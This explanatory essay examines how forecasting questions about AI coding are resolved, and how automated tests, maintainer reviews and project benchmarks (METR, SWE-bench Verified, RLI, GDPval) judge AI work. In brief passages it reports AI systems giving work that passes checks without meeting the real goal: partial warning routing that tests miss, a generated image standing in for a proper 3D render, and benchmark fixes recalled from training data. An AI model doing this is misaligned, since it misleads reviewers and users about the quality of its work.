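A question with an exact numerical threshold can still be annulled. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) had a precise threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but a "yes" also required a government finding. Metaculus annulled it when the community forecast was 90%. Metaculus also annulled a question about when AI would make better Metaculus forecasts than humans, which had attracted 185 forecasters.

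The second troubled question is Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able*, a market on whether AI could write a "sophisticated" program of 2,000 lines. Its creator, Logan Zoellner, defined "sophisticated" as having multiple user interfaces, a database, several threads running at once, and a way to combine the output of several advanced AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old. The AI had to write the whole program from a design document in plain English, without human help. Anyone who can read code could check most of the listed features, but they mainly measure the program's complexity. The quality threshold was that the program "runs correct" and meets the document's requirements.

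Traders soon found gaps in the question. One objected that Zoellner's example, a game similar to *Genshin Impact*, was impossible in 2,000 lines. Zoellner answered that it was only an example and reserved the right to add requirements that were "implied but not stated", such as a usable interface. Zoellner also promised to be "extremely generous in the AI's favor" if the result was at all close. Traders had to guess whether the extra requirements or the generosity would matter more.

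One change to the rules was probably an accident. Zoellner had mentioned a prompt of 500 words, decided that this was too short, and raised the limit to "3000 words/500 lines". Manifold adds AI-written summaries of creators' comments to the rules, and its summary of this comment gave 500 lines as the required length of the program, though Zoellner seems to have meant the prompt. Zoellner later estimated that the best model could consistently write about 250 lines and was about three doublings away from success, which implies a target of about 2,000 lines. The 500-line version stayed in the market's description, so a trader who relied on it would have been betting on a program a quarter of the intended length.

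Zoellner tightened the rules in 2025 to exclude prompts refined through long exchanges with a model, and planned to identify these by professional judgment. The probability on Manifold fell from 57%, when only four people had traded, to 12% late in 2025, when 26 had. Some of that fall presumably reflects slow progress as the deadline approached, but the tighter rules and the larger number of traders could also have contributed.

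The Manifold market on refactoring a 10,000-line codebase specified a success rate of about 95%, but its creator had no way to measure it. The creator planned to use public benchmarks, which they admitted didn't exist yet, and to fall back on the consensus of online forums.

The market's comments suggest that a consensus would be hard to find. One trader asked whether Google's Gemini Ultra could already do the task. Another thought that a system meeting the conditions would eliminate 90% of software engineering jobs overnight. Later, one trader wrote that GPT-5 and Claude Code could do it together, and another thought the criteria were too loose to justify investing much.

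Manifold traders put the chance at 36% when 103 of them had taken part, and at 30% in August 2025, when 141 had. The complaint about loose criteria is a reason to distrust both estimates. If people who understand the technology stay away because they can't predict how the resolver will decide, the estimates mostly reflect the views of traders who don't mind that uncertainty.

### The case for a measurable proxy

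To avoid these disputes, a question writer can use a measurable proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what people care about. For example, Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* depends on the score in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug-fixing tasks. An AI succeeds at a task only if its change makes all the project's tests pass. Any two people who looked up the score would resolve the market the same way, and a creator who dislikes AI companies couldn't easily bias the result. Forecasters can also spend their time studying AI instead of guessing how the resolver will judge it.

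The main danger is that the proxy ends up measuring something other than the original subject. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) is about solving coding problems on the first try, but the question's web address still contains the words "competent programmers". Competition problems are short and exactly stated, so a programmer who is excellent at them may still be poor at finding out what a shopkeeper wants from an invoicing program.

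A proxy that is closer to real work tends to need more conditions, and any of them can cause the question to resolve wrongly. Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself a full web application?* requires a program of at least 2,000 lines and a full year of operation with at least 100 active users in any 28-day window. During that year the AI has to add at least four features and fix at least 20 bugs. Meeting the requirements for users and time in service is good evidence that the application is fit for use. But an AI whose application had only 12 bugs all year would fail because it couldn't fix 20. The creator could instead have required the AI to fix 90% of the bugs that users report.

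Company announcements are even easier to observe than benchmark scores. Rocket Drew, a journalist at The Information, reports that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing that it had reached AGI. A company decides when to announce this partly for commercial and legal reasons, so these prices may reflect OpenAI's plans more than its technology.

### The case for a trusted judge

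A judge can examine the actual program and consider things the question writer didn't foresee. If an AI fixed 12 bugs out of 12, a sensible judge would let it pass. A judge can also reject a program that satisfies every written condition but is useless.

James Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, recalls that almost everyone thought it was crazy to let people create a market, trade in it and then resolve it by their own judgment. He considers this freedom a large part of the site's success. It makes questions easy to write, and the creator often knows the subject better than a moderator would.

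One of Grugett's own markets, *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, shows how well this can work. Grugett described a process in which an agent submits a pull request and Grugett leaves only a few comments before merging it, all in less than 30 minutes. An attempt the day before had failed. When the market closed, Grugett gave Claude Code a small feature to build, and it succeeded. The test was realistic because the work was useful to the person judging it, but a single trial is weak evidence for "regularly" or for the "fairly reliably" in the description.

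A more serious dispute arose over Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*. A user called vluzko created both this market and the one on Marcus's sentence. The written criteria describe the work of a programmer just out of university, who takes a task in ordinary language, edits the code, writes tests, submits a pull request and discusses the requirements with managers. In January 2026, vluzko resolved the market no, writing that the call felt "incredibly close" but that it still wasn't useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's workload and only review the results.

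A trader, AdamK, objected that this was a different standard from the written one. The description required the AI to go through a series of steps, and AdamK argued that "just out of undergrad" doesn't imply a high level of skill. AdamK consulted three AI systems, which agreed that the answer should be yes. Another trader, IsaacKing, had spent over $200 trying and failing to get Claude to build a project that any junior developer worth hiring could supposedly do easily. AdamK doubted that even 80% of new graduates could have met that specification in 80 hours.

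Both sides had a point. An answer vluzko gave years earlier supports the stricter reading. When a trader asked how good the AI had to be, vluzko said it should be as good as an entry-level coder, and that the simplest way for the question to resolve "yes" was for companies to start using AI for such work. But traders had to find that answer among the comments, and being useful to one experienced programmer is a different test from being as good as a median graduate.

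vluzko also defended the decision by pointing out that the market price agreed with it. This is weaker support than it seems. Traders bet on what the creator will decide, so a low price may simply mean that they had correctly guessed vluzko would be strict. If the creator then treats the price as evidence, the reasoning is partly circular.

Some creators reduce the conflict of interest by not trading. The creator of a Manifold market on Marcus's predictions planned to resolve it by "general consensus" and declined to bet because that standard is poorly defined. Another user offered tighter criteria, but the creator doubted that they would be any more likely to produce the correct answer.

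The creator of Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* also stayed out of the trading. If nobody ran the test, the market would resolve to the creator's percentage confidence that one engineer could have made an existing AI succeed with four months of work. This deals with the same difficulty that the Marcus–Brundage judges face and avoids forcing a doubtful case into a yes or a no, but traders then have to predict how confident the creator will be.

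Another option is to let a community decide. Khoja proposes a bet on whether AI can completely rewrite an open-source project of more than 500,000 lines from C into Rust. The open-source community would have to mostly agree, after several months, that the rewrite worked. The delay gives users time to find faults. But "mostly agree" is also vague, and the loudest commenters may not have used the program.

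A resolution council is a more formal method, in which a panel, usually chosen in advance, settles the question by its best judgment. Question writers have suggested councils for questions with no agreed statistic, such as how much of the world's labour AI has automated. Several judges are less likely than one creator to impose an eccentric standard, but they need to be willing to do the work and to know more at the end than the forecasters did. They will know more if they inspect a finished program, but may not if they have to guess whether an AI could have written one.

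Benchmarks and frozen bug searches both go out of date, so such proxies are usually better for questions that close within a year, and a judge is usually better for a question about 2029. The judge should commit in advance to some of the observations that will decide the question, as Grugett did with the 30-minute limit.

### How to price unclear criteria

A forecaster who doesn't know how the resolver will interpret a question can list the plausible readings. For each reading *i*, the forecaster estimates the probability *w*ᵢ that the resolver adopts it and the probability *p*ᵢ that AI succeeds under it. The probability of a "yes" is then the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

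Here is an example with invented numbers and three readings of "bug-free":

| Reading | Weight | Chance that AI succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious bugs | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| No more bugs than a professional's version | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| No bugs that a thorough search can find | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.685 |

The forecaster should answer 68.5%, although this isn't the chance that AI succeeds under any of the three readings.

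Beliefs about the resolver can matter about as much as beliefs about AI. If the forecaster moves a weight of 0.1 from the loosest reading to the strictest, the answer falls from 68.5% to 60.5%. News about AI that affected only the middle reading would have to lower that reading's success probability from 60% to about 33% to have the same effect. An hour spent studying the resolver's past decisions may therefore improve the forecast more than an hour spent on the latest benchmark results. For example, traders in the market on Marcus's sentence should probably give more weight to strict readings now that they have seen how vluzko resolved the market on entry-level coders.

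Estimating how often the readings would disagree also helps. If we assume for simplicity that a program that meets a stricter reading also meets the looser ones, there is a 15% chance that AI meets all three readings, a 45% chance that it meets only the two looser ones, a 35% chance that it meets only the loosest, and a 5% chance that it meets none. The resolver's choice of reading decides the answer in the two middle cases, which together have a probability of 80%, so rewriting such a question would help more than finding better forecasters.

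The simple sum assumes that the resolver's choice of reading doesn't depend on how well AI does, which may be wrong. If AI meets only the loosest reading, its many visible failures might make the resolver less forgiving and lower the chance of adopting that reading from 50% to 30%. The overall forecast would then drop from 68.5% to 61.5%. A forecaster who expects this kind of effect should estimate the weights separately for each outcome.

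Annulment can distort the forecast much more. Since an annulled question doesn't affect anyone's score, a forecaster does best by giving the probability of "yes" among the cases in which the question resolves. If Metaculus annulled the example whenever the three readings disagreed, only the 15% chance of a clear "yes" and the 5% chance of a clear "no" would remain. The right forecast would then be 0.15/0.20, or 75%, which a reader could easily mistake for the overall chance of a clear success.

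The easiest remedy is to ask the resolver for clarification early. vluzko complained, with some justification, that traders had almost four years to request clarifications. AdamK replied that it is good practice to invite discussion before resolving an ambiguous question. Creators and traders would both benefit from discussing two or three borderline programs at the start, before anyone knows which answer will be profitable.

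### Comparing estimates from different platforms

Wording is probably not the main cause of the gap between Metaculus at 95% and Manifold at 80%. Manifold's rule, no more bugs than a human's version, is easier to meet than a literal "bug-free", and its rules don't require reliability. Those differences should have made Manifold's number the higher one.

The dates explain a little of the gap, since the Manifold price is from July 2025 and the Metaculus estimate is from that autumn. But the Metaculus estimate had already reached 90% in October 2024, so if it rose steadily, the gap in July 2025 was still more than ten points. Both figures predate all models released in 2026.

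The way the platforms work probably explains more. A Manifold trader commits play money that may be tied up until the market resolves. Someone who was certain of a "yes" in July 2025 could buy at 0.80 and receive 1 at the end of 2029, a return of about 5% a year. Someone who put the probability at 95% would expect about 4%. Traders who can find a mistake in a market that closes next month have little reason to correct this one. Metaculus forecasters don't stake anything, so they don't have this reason to hold back.

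Forecasting crowds differ in size and background, and a small bet can move the price in a small market. In Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability*, a bet of 10 units of play money moved the price from 39% to 45%. After that market opened, its creator clarified that an AI must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work apart from AI research. The price chart therefore combines forecasts made before and after the clarification.

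Even two estimates on the same page can come from different times. When Metaculus showed the bug-free question at 90%, Anthony's question about turning described rules into code stood at 63%. Anthony's question had already closed but had not been resolved, so its 63% may have been based on older evidence about AI.

A better way to measure the effect of wording is to ask the same people several versions of a question on the same day, with the same resolver. Otherwise, a difference of 10 or 15 points between platforms is weak evidence of how much the threshold matters, because the forecasters, dates or resolvers may also differ.

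## Comparing automated tests with human reviewers

With code, researchers can measure the effect of the quality threshold directly by having both automated tests and the project's maintainers judge the same AI-written changes. METR did this for part of SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited coding benchmark. On average, the AI models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

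### How SWE-bench Verified marks a change

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from an issue (a bug report or request) that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, with three developers checking each task for a clear description and suitable tests.

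The grader runs two sets of tests on the AI's version of the code, which Epoch AI calls Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass, and all of them must pass. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-Pass tests already passed on the old code, so a failure means the AI broke something.

Automated tests can pass work that doesn't meet the quality threshold (a false pass) or fail work that does (a false failure). False passes can happen because tests only check behaviour that somebody thought to test, and they don't measure whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or leaves unrelated files alone.

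*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer benchmark, gives a good example. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the long ones will be split between two places. Under the task's criteria, this is a reason not to merge the code.

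### METR's blinded review

In the METR study, published in March 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues recruited four maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which together with the human-written ones covered 95 of the benchmark's issues. The AI-written pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

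The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that human developers had written for the same issues and the projects had merged. They knew some of the pull requests were from humans, but METR didn't tell them which. They either accepted each change or asked for corrections, and gave their main reason. In the main analysis, they saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

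The gap of 24.2 points has a standard error of 2.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them could come from the projects or from how strict each reviewer was.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other changes had more serious faults: they broke other code or didn't fix the issue, even though they had passed every test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in its test-passing work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

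### Why maintainers turned down merged human work

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their own projects had merged all of them. METR attributes this to subjectivity about the final details. On average, the maintainers thought the human changes were about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated around 85% of the changes at least 80% of the way there. So they mostly agreed that the work was nearly right, but sometimes disagreed with the original decision that it was good enough to merge. They may also have rejected some changes because they were reading old work without the original discussion.

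METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. All the human changes pass the automated tests, so the same adjustment leaves the test scores unchanged.

METR's average gap is 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together these imply roughly the following averages:

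| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI attempts, average of five models | 58% | 23% | 33% |

METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. On average, they rejected about 60% before the adjustment and about 40% after it.

The adjusted score of 50% means that maintainers in the sample accepted the AI's attempts half as often as merged human work. Using it to estimate how many of the AI's attempts are good enough requires assuming that reviewers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. If they also accept 10% of bad changes by mistake, the share of good changes, *t*, satisfies 0.68*t* + 0.10(1 − *t*) = 0.34, which makes it about 41% instead of 50%.

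The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A raw score of 34% could therefore be adjusted to anything from 42% to 62%. The average gap could be anything from about 16 to 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

### How far the result reaches

METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

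The review also differed from ordinary practice, and the differences did not all favor the same side. The maintainers had no continuous integration (tools that automatically run tests and style checks on each submission), though METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. Because the issues were old, a maintainer might have recognized a human change from the project's history, which would make the human baseline too high. But METR also told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for the AI to meet.

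METR also found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests. This is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the standard error is 5.5 and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points. When METR includes only models that were the best available at release, which removes GPT-5, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The evidence for the size of the gap is much stronger, and task horizons are also considerably shorter when METR recomputes them from the merge decisions.

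### Larger tasks, and no acceptances

METR had made a smaller comparison seven months earlier, in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a project of about 100,000 lines. The issues had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none could be merged without changes.

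Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but one still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults in the code. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable. That is about a third of the time the original work took, so a rejected change could still save a developer time.

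It would be a mistake to compare the zero from August 2025 with the 33% from March 2026 and conclude that AI had improved that much, because the two studies applied different standards to different work:

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines | 95, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
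| Reviewers | METR staff, not blinded | Project maintainers, not told who wrote what |
| Missing tests | A reason to reject | Ignored |
| Human baseline | None | 68% |

The August attempts would have fallen short even if missing tests were ignored, since every one had at least three of the five kinds of fault METR looked for. None of the four test-passing changes was acceptable, but that is a tiny sample. Even if maintainers would have accepted half of all test-passing changes, they would reject all four about 6% of the time. The August study is better evidence about which faults the tests missed than about how often AI work is acceptable.

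### When tests fail good work

In the March study, maintainers also reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one issue (3.7%). METR hadn't chosen these changes at random, and a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Correcting for a rate of 3.7% barely changed METR's results.

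OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an AI that fixes the problem but gives the function a different name fails the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task described a single fault in a function from the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

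These findings are compatible with METR's figure of 1 in 27. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model found hard, and bad tests should be most common among such problems. It also counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted attempts that were good enough to merge. An AI can easily write a bad solution to a task that also has bad tests.

False failures matter more as models improve. A model that fails 60% of tasks probably fails most of them because its solutions are wrong. But when OpenAI wrote about the benchmark, the best published score was 80.9%, which leaves about 96 failures, and OpenAI had found about 82 flawed tasks. The Manifold market on SWE-bench Verified requires a score of 95%, or 475 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved every task OpenAI hadn't identified as flawed would still need to pass 57 of the flawed ones.

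A model could pass the tests by reproducing answers from its training data. OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination: models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the project's later release notes.

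OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, and others have tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in an AI-assisted review. The best models were already passing 80.3% of tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

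### Evidence on 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blinded review with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects write its tasks and list the faults that would stop them from merging a change. Tests check the code's behaviour, other programs check style and whether the AI changed too much, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A change with any blocking fault scores zero, and other changes score according to how many of the remaining criteria they meet.

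In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. A change with no blocking faults can still lose points for style, so these scores aren't acceptance rates, and the share of changes without blocking faults must be at least as high as the score.

The benchmark suggests that current models still often fall short of what maintainers ask for, but it can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. Its tasks are harder, and no maintainer reviews the AI's work directly. Cognition also doesn't report how human work scores under the same rules. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks often found faults in the merged version. Some merged human work might therefore fail too.

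Raising the standard affects some models much more than others. The eight models that Cognition compares scored within 11 points of each other on FrontierCode 1.1, but were spread over 28 points on version 2.0, which has more blocking criteria and larger tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while Kimi K3 lost more than 26. So the estimated gap between two models also depends on the threshold.

Maintainers' accounts are mixed. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, now involve AI, and writes that over the past year AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem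 or treats only a symptom. These are impressions from two projects with different contributors, but they suggest that METR's numbers from older models could be out of date while the basic problem remains.

### Why ordinary merge records aren't enough

The number of AI pull requests that projects merge depends on much more than quality, so it is an imperfect measure for question writers who want to avoid a special review. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. When a project receives more submissions than its maintainers can read, a change may go unmerged because nobody reviewed it.

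The standard can also change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that merge rates for AI changes have risen over time for some kinds of work and fallen for others. Stricter reviewing or harder integration could explain the falls.

Who submits the change also matters. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that they cared whether the submitter explained the change, responded to comments and would take responsibility for it after the merge. They didn't reject work simply because an AI wrote it. Maintainers' concerns about the submitter are sensible, but they make an ordinary merge decision partly a judgment of the person behind the AI. Hiding the author removes much of this influence.

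Maintainers also accept work that doesn't do what its author promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged AI changes that were supposed to make software faster. Nine gave no significant improvement or made things worse. Reviewers can see whether code is tidy by reading it, but they may have to run it to find out whether it is fast.

### Choosing tests, reviewers or both

The following procedure is for someone who has to decide how a question about AI-written code will be judged.

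1. Ask whether a written specification covers everything the question is about. If the AI has to reproduce the output of an existing program, tests are enough. If the claim is that a team would use the code and maintain it, the question needs reviewers as well.

2. Try out the tests before relying on them. They should fail on the original code and on a deliberately lazy solution, and pass on a known good solution and on another valid one that works differently. Lu and colleagues make their task authors attempt both the lazy solution and the alternative. The AI's own tests shouldn't count. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked at 86,156 changes to test files by coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak explicit checks of the result or none.

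3. Run the tests first, then send reviewers everything that passes and a random sample of what fails. The sample shows how often the tests fail good work. It should be larger than METR's 27 issues: if reviewers would accept 4 out of 100 failed changes, the true rate is probably below 10%.

4. Write down the reviewers' rules. They need to know which faults block acceptance, whether missing tests or documentation count, and how many rounds of corrections the AI gets. One round of comments would be closer to normal practice than METR's single attempt, and would probably raise the AI's score.

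5. Include human work and hide who wrote what. Changes that no project has merged yet are best, because reviewers can't recognize them. With 47 human changes, the baseline is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and with 200 it is uncertain by about 6. Two reviewers should judge some of the same changes independently, so that a strict reviewer doesn't look like a strict project.

6. State whether the raw or the adjusted rate decides the answer. If the question asks whether maintainers accept at least half of the AI's changes, a raw rate of 34% means "no", but METR's adjustment turns it into a "yes".

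A question writer who can't afford reviewers can use tests alone, but the title should then ask whether the AI's code "passes the tests" instead of whether it is "production ready".

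## Judging a whole project that an AI is said to have finished

METR's maintainers judged small changes, whose human-written versions averaged about 17 lines. Many claims about AI concern much larger work, such as a whole program or an advertising video, and scorers have to decide what counts as finished. Scores also depend heavily on which projects the scorers pick. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about 39% of the tasks in one benchmark and 1.7% of the projects in another.

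### What three benchmarks count as finished

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI, and is described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most of its 240 projects are past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, for $41 each on average. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the version that the professional delivered. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the ten public projects, including one that asks for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds and another that asks for a custom arrangement of *Singing in the Rain*. The professionals reported spending a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9.

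An AI passes a project if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version does and a "reasonable client" would accept it. Three evaluators compare the two versions, and the majority decides. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects it passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but found that work could meet the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

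OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work more broadly. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which span 44 occupations. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation rank the AI's and the professional's versions without being told which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

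MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, uses hidden tests instead of judges. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the benchmark has 25 programs to recreate, and the AI's version must produce exactly the same output as the original. Epoch AI allows large budgets, and one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Freelance projects, mostly with visual output | Office tasks, mostly research and writing | Recreating existing programs |
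| Human time | 29 hours on average | 7 hours on average | Months for the hardest, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Who judges | Three evaluators, by majority | Experts, without labels | Automated grader |
| Quality threshold | As good as the professional's version and acceptable to a client | Preferred to the professional's version, or tied | Same output as the original |

MirrorCode's threshold is absolute, unlike the comparative ones in the RLI and GDPval, so a single wrong output can decide the result. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, the 16,000-line toolkit, in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best attempts passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command that edits dates. Epoch AI admits that these attempts don't strictly complete the task, but calls gotree solved because they do essentially everything the original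 does. Most users would probably agree, but a forecasting question that required an AI to pass every hidden test would have to resolve "no".

All three benchmarks leave out much of what a shopkeeper would need from a programmer. The RLI excludes projects that involve talking to the client. It also excludes back-end development (the parts of a program that users don't see), because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web viewer. GDPval's tasks also come fully specified, with no conversation. In MirrorCode, the AI never has to find out what anyone wants, because the original program already determines that.

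### How far to trust the judges

The RLI's evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all the AI's work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). But Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every apparent success, so false passes are probably rare. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, on much closer comparisons.

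The RLI's evaluators took 11 minutes per project on average, while GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison. Eleven minutes is plenty of time to notice that a video lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, an error that did occur, but probably not enough to find a subtle mistake in an architect's plan.

GDPval's experts also didn't know which version came from the AI, although they could sometimes guess, for example when Grok referred to itself by name. The RLI's evaluators know which version is the professional's, and nobody has measured how often a second freelancer's work would pass. If it passed 68% of the time, like the human changes in METR's review, METR's adjustment would raise the best RLI score so far from 15.8% to about 23%. That is a real difference, but it would still leave a large gap with GDPval.

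Human evaluators are slow and expensive, which makes an AI replacement appealing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the team tuned until its pass rate on older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

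One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this, and AI agents are still bad at using such software. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. A question about which of two AI models is better could therefore rely on an AI judge, but a question about whether any AI model will reach 50% shouldn't.

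### The same models, two pictures

The AI agent Manus did best on the RLI at launch, completing six of the 240 projects (2.5%). On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. A reader would have concluded from the RLI results that AI could do almost no freelance work, and from the GDPval results that it was close to matching experienced professionals.

Published scores are available for OpenAI's models on both benchmarks. The later scores come from Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

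| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | RLI, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, because GPT-5.2's GDPval score comes from its highest reasoning setting and its RLI score from a medium one. OpenAI also runs GDPval on its own models, and it published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about that model's test scores.

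Measured in percentage points, progress on the RLI looks slower than it was. GPT-5 completed four projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, almost four times as many. Claude Fable 5 then completed 38, or 15.8%. With only 240 projects, the 95% interval for that percentage from chance alone is roughly 12% to 21%.

Fable 5's first published score was slightly higher, at 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. The report explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

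Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better working conditions. In the first round, the agents had one hour per project, little relevant software and a $30 budget. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The newer scores are a better guide to what AI can do, but the comparison with 2025 exaggerates how much the models improved.

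### Separating the threshold from the tasks

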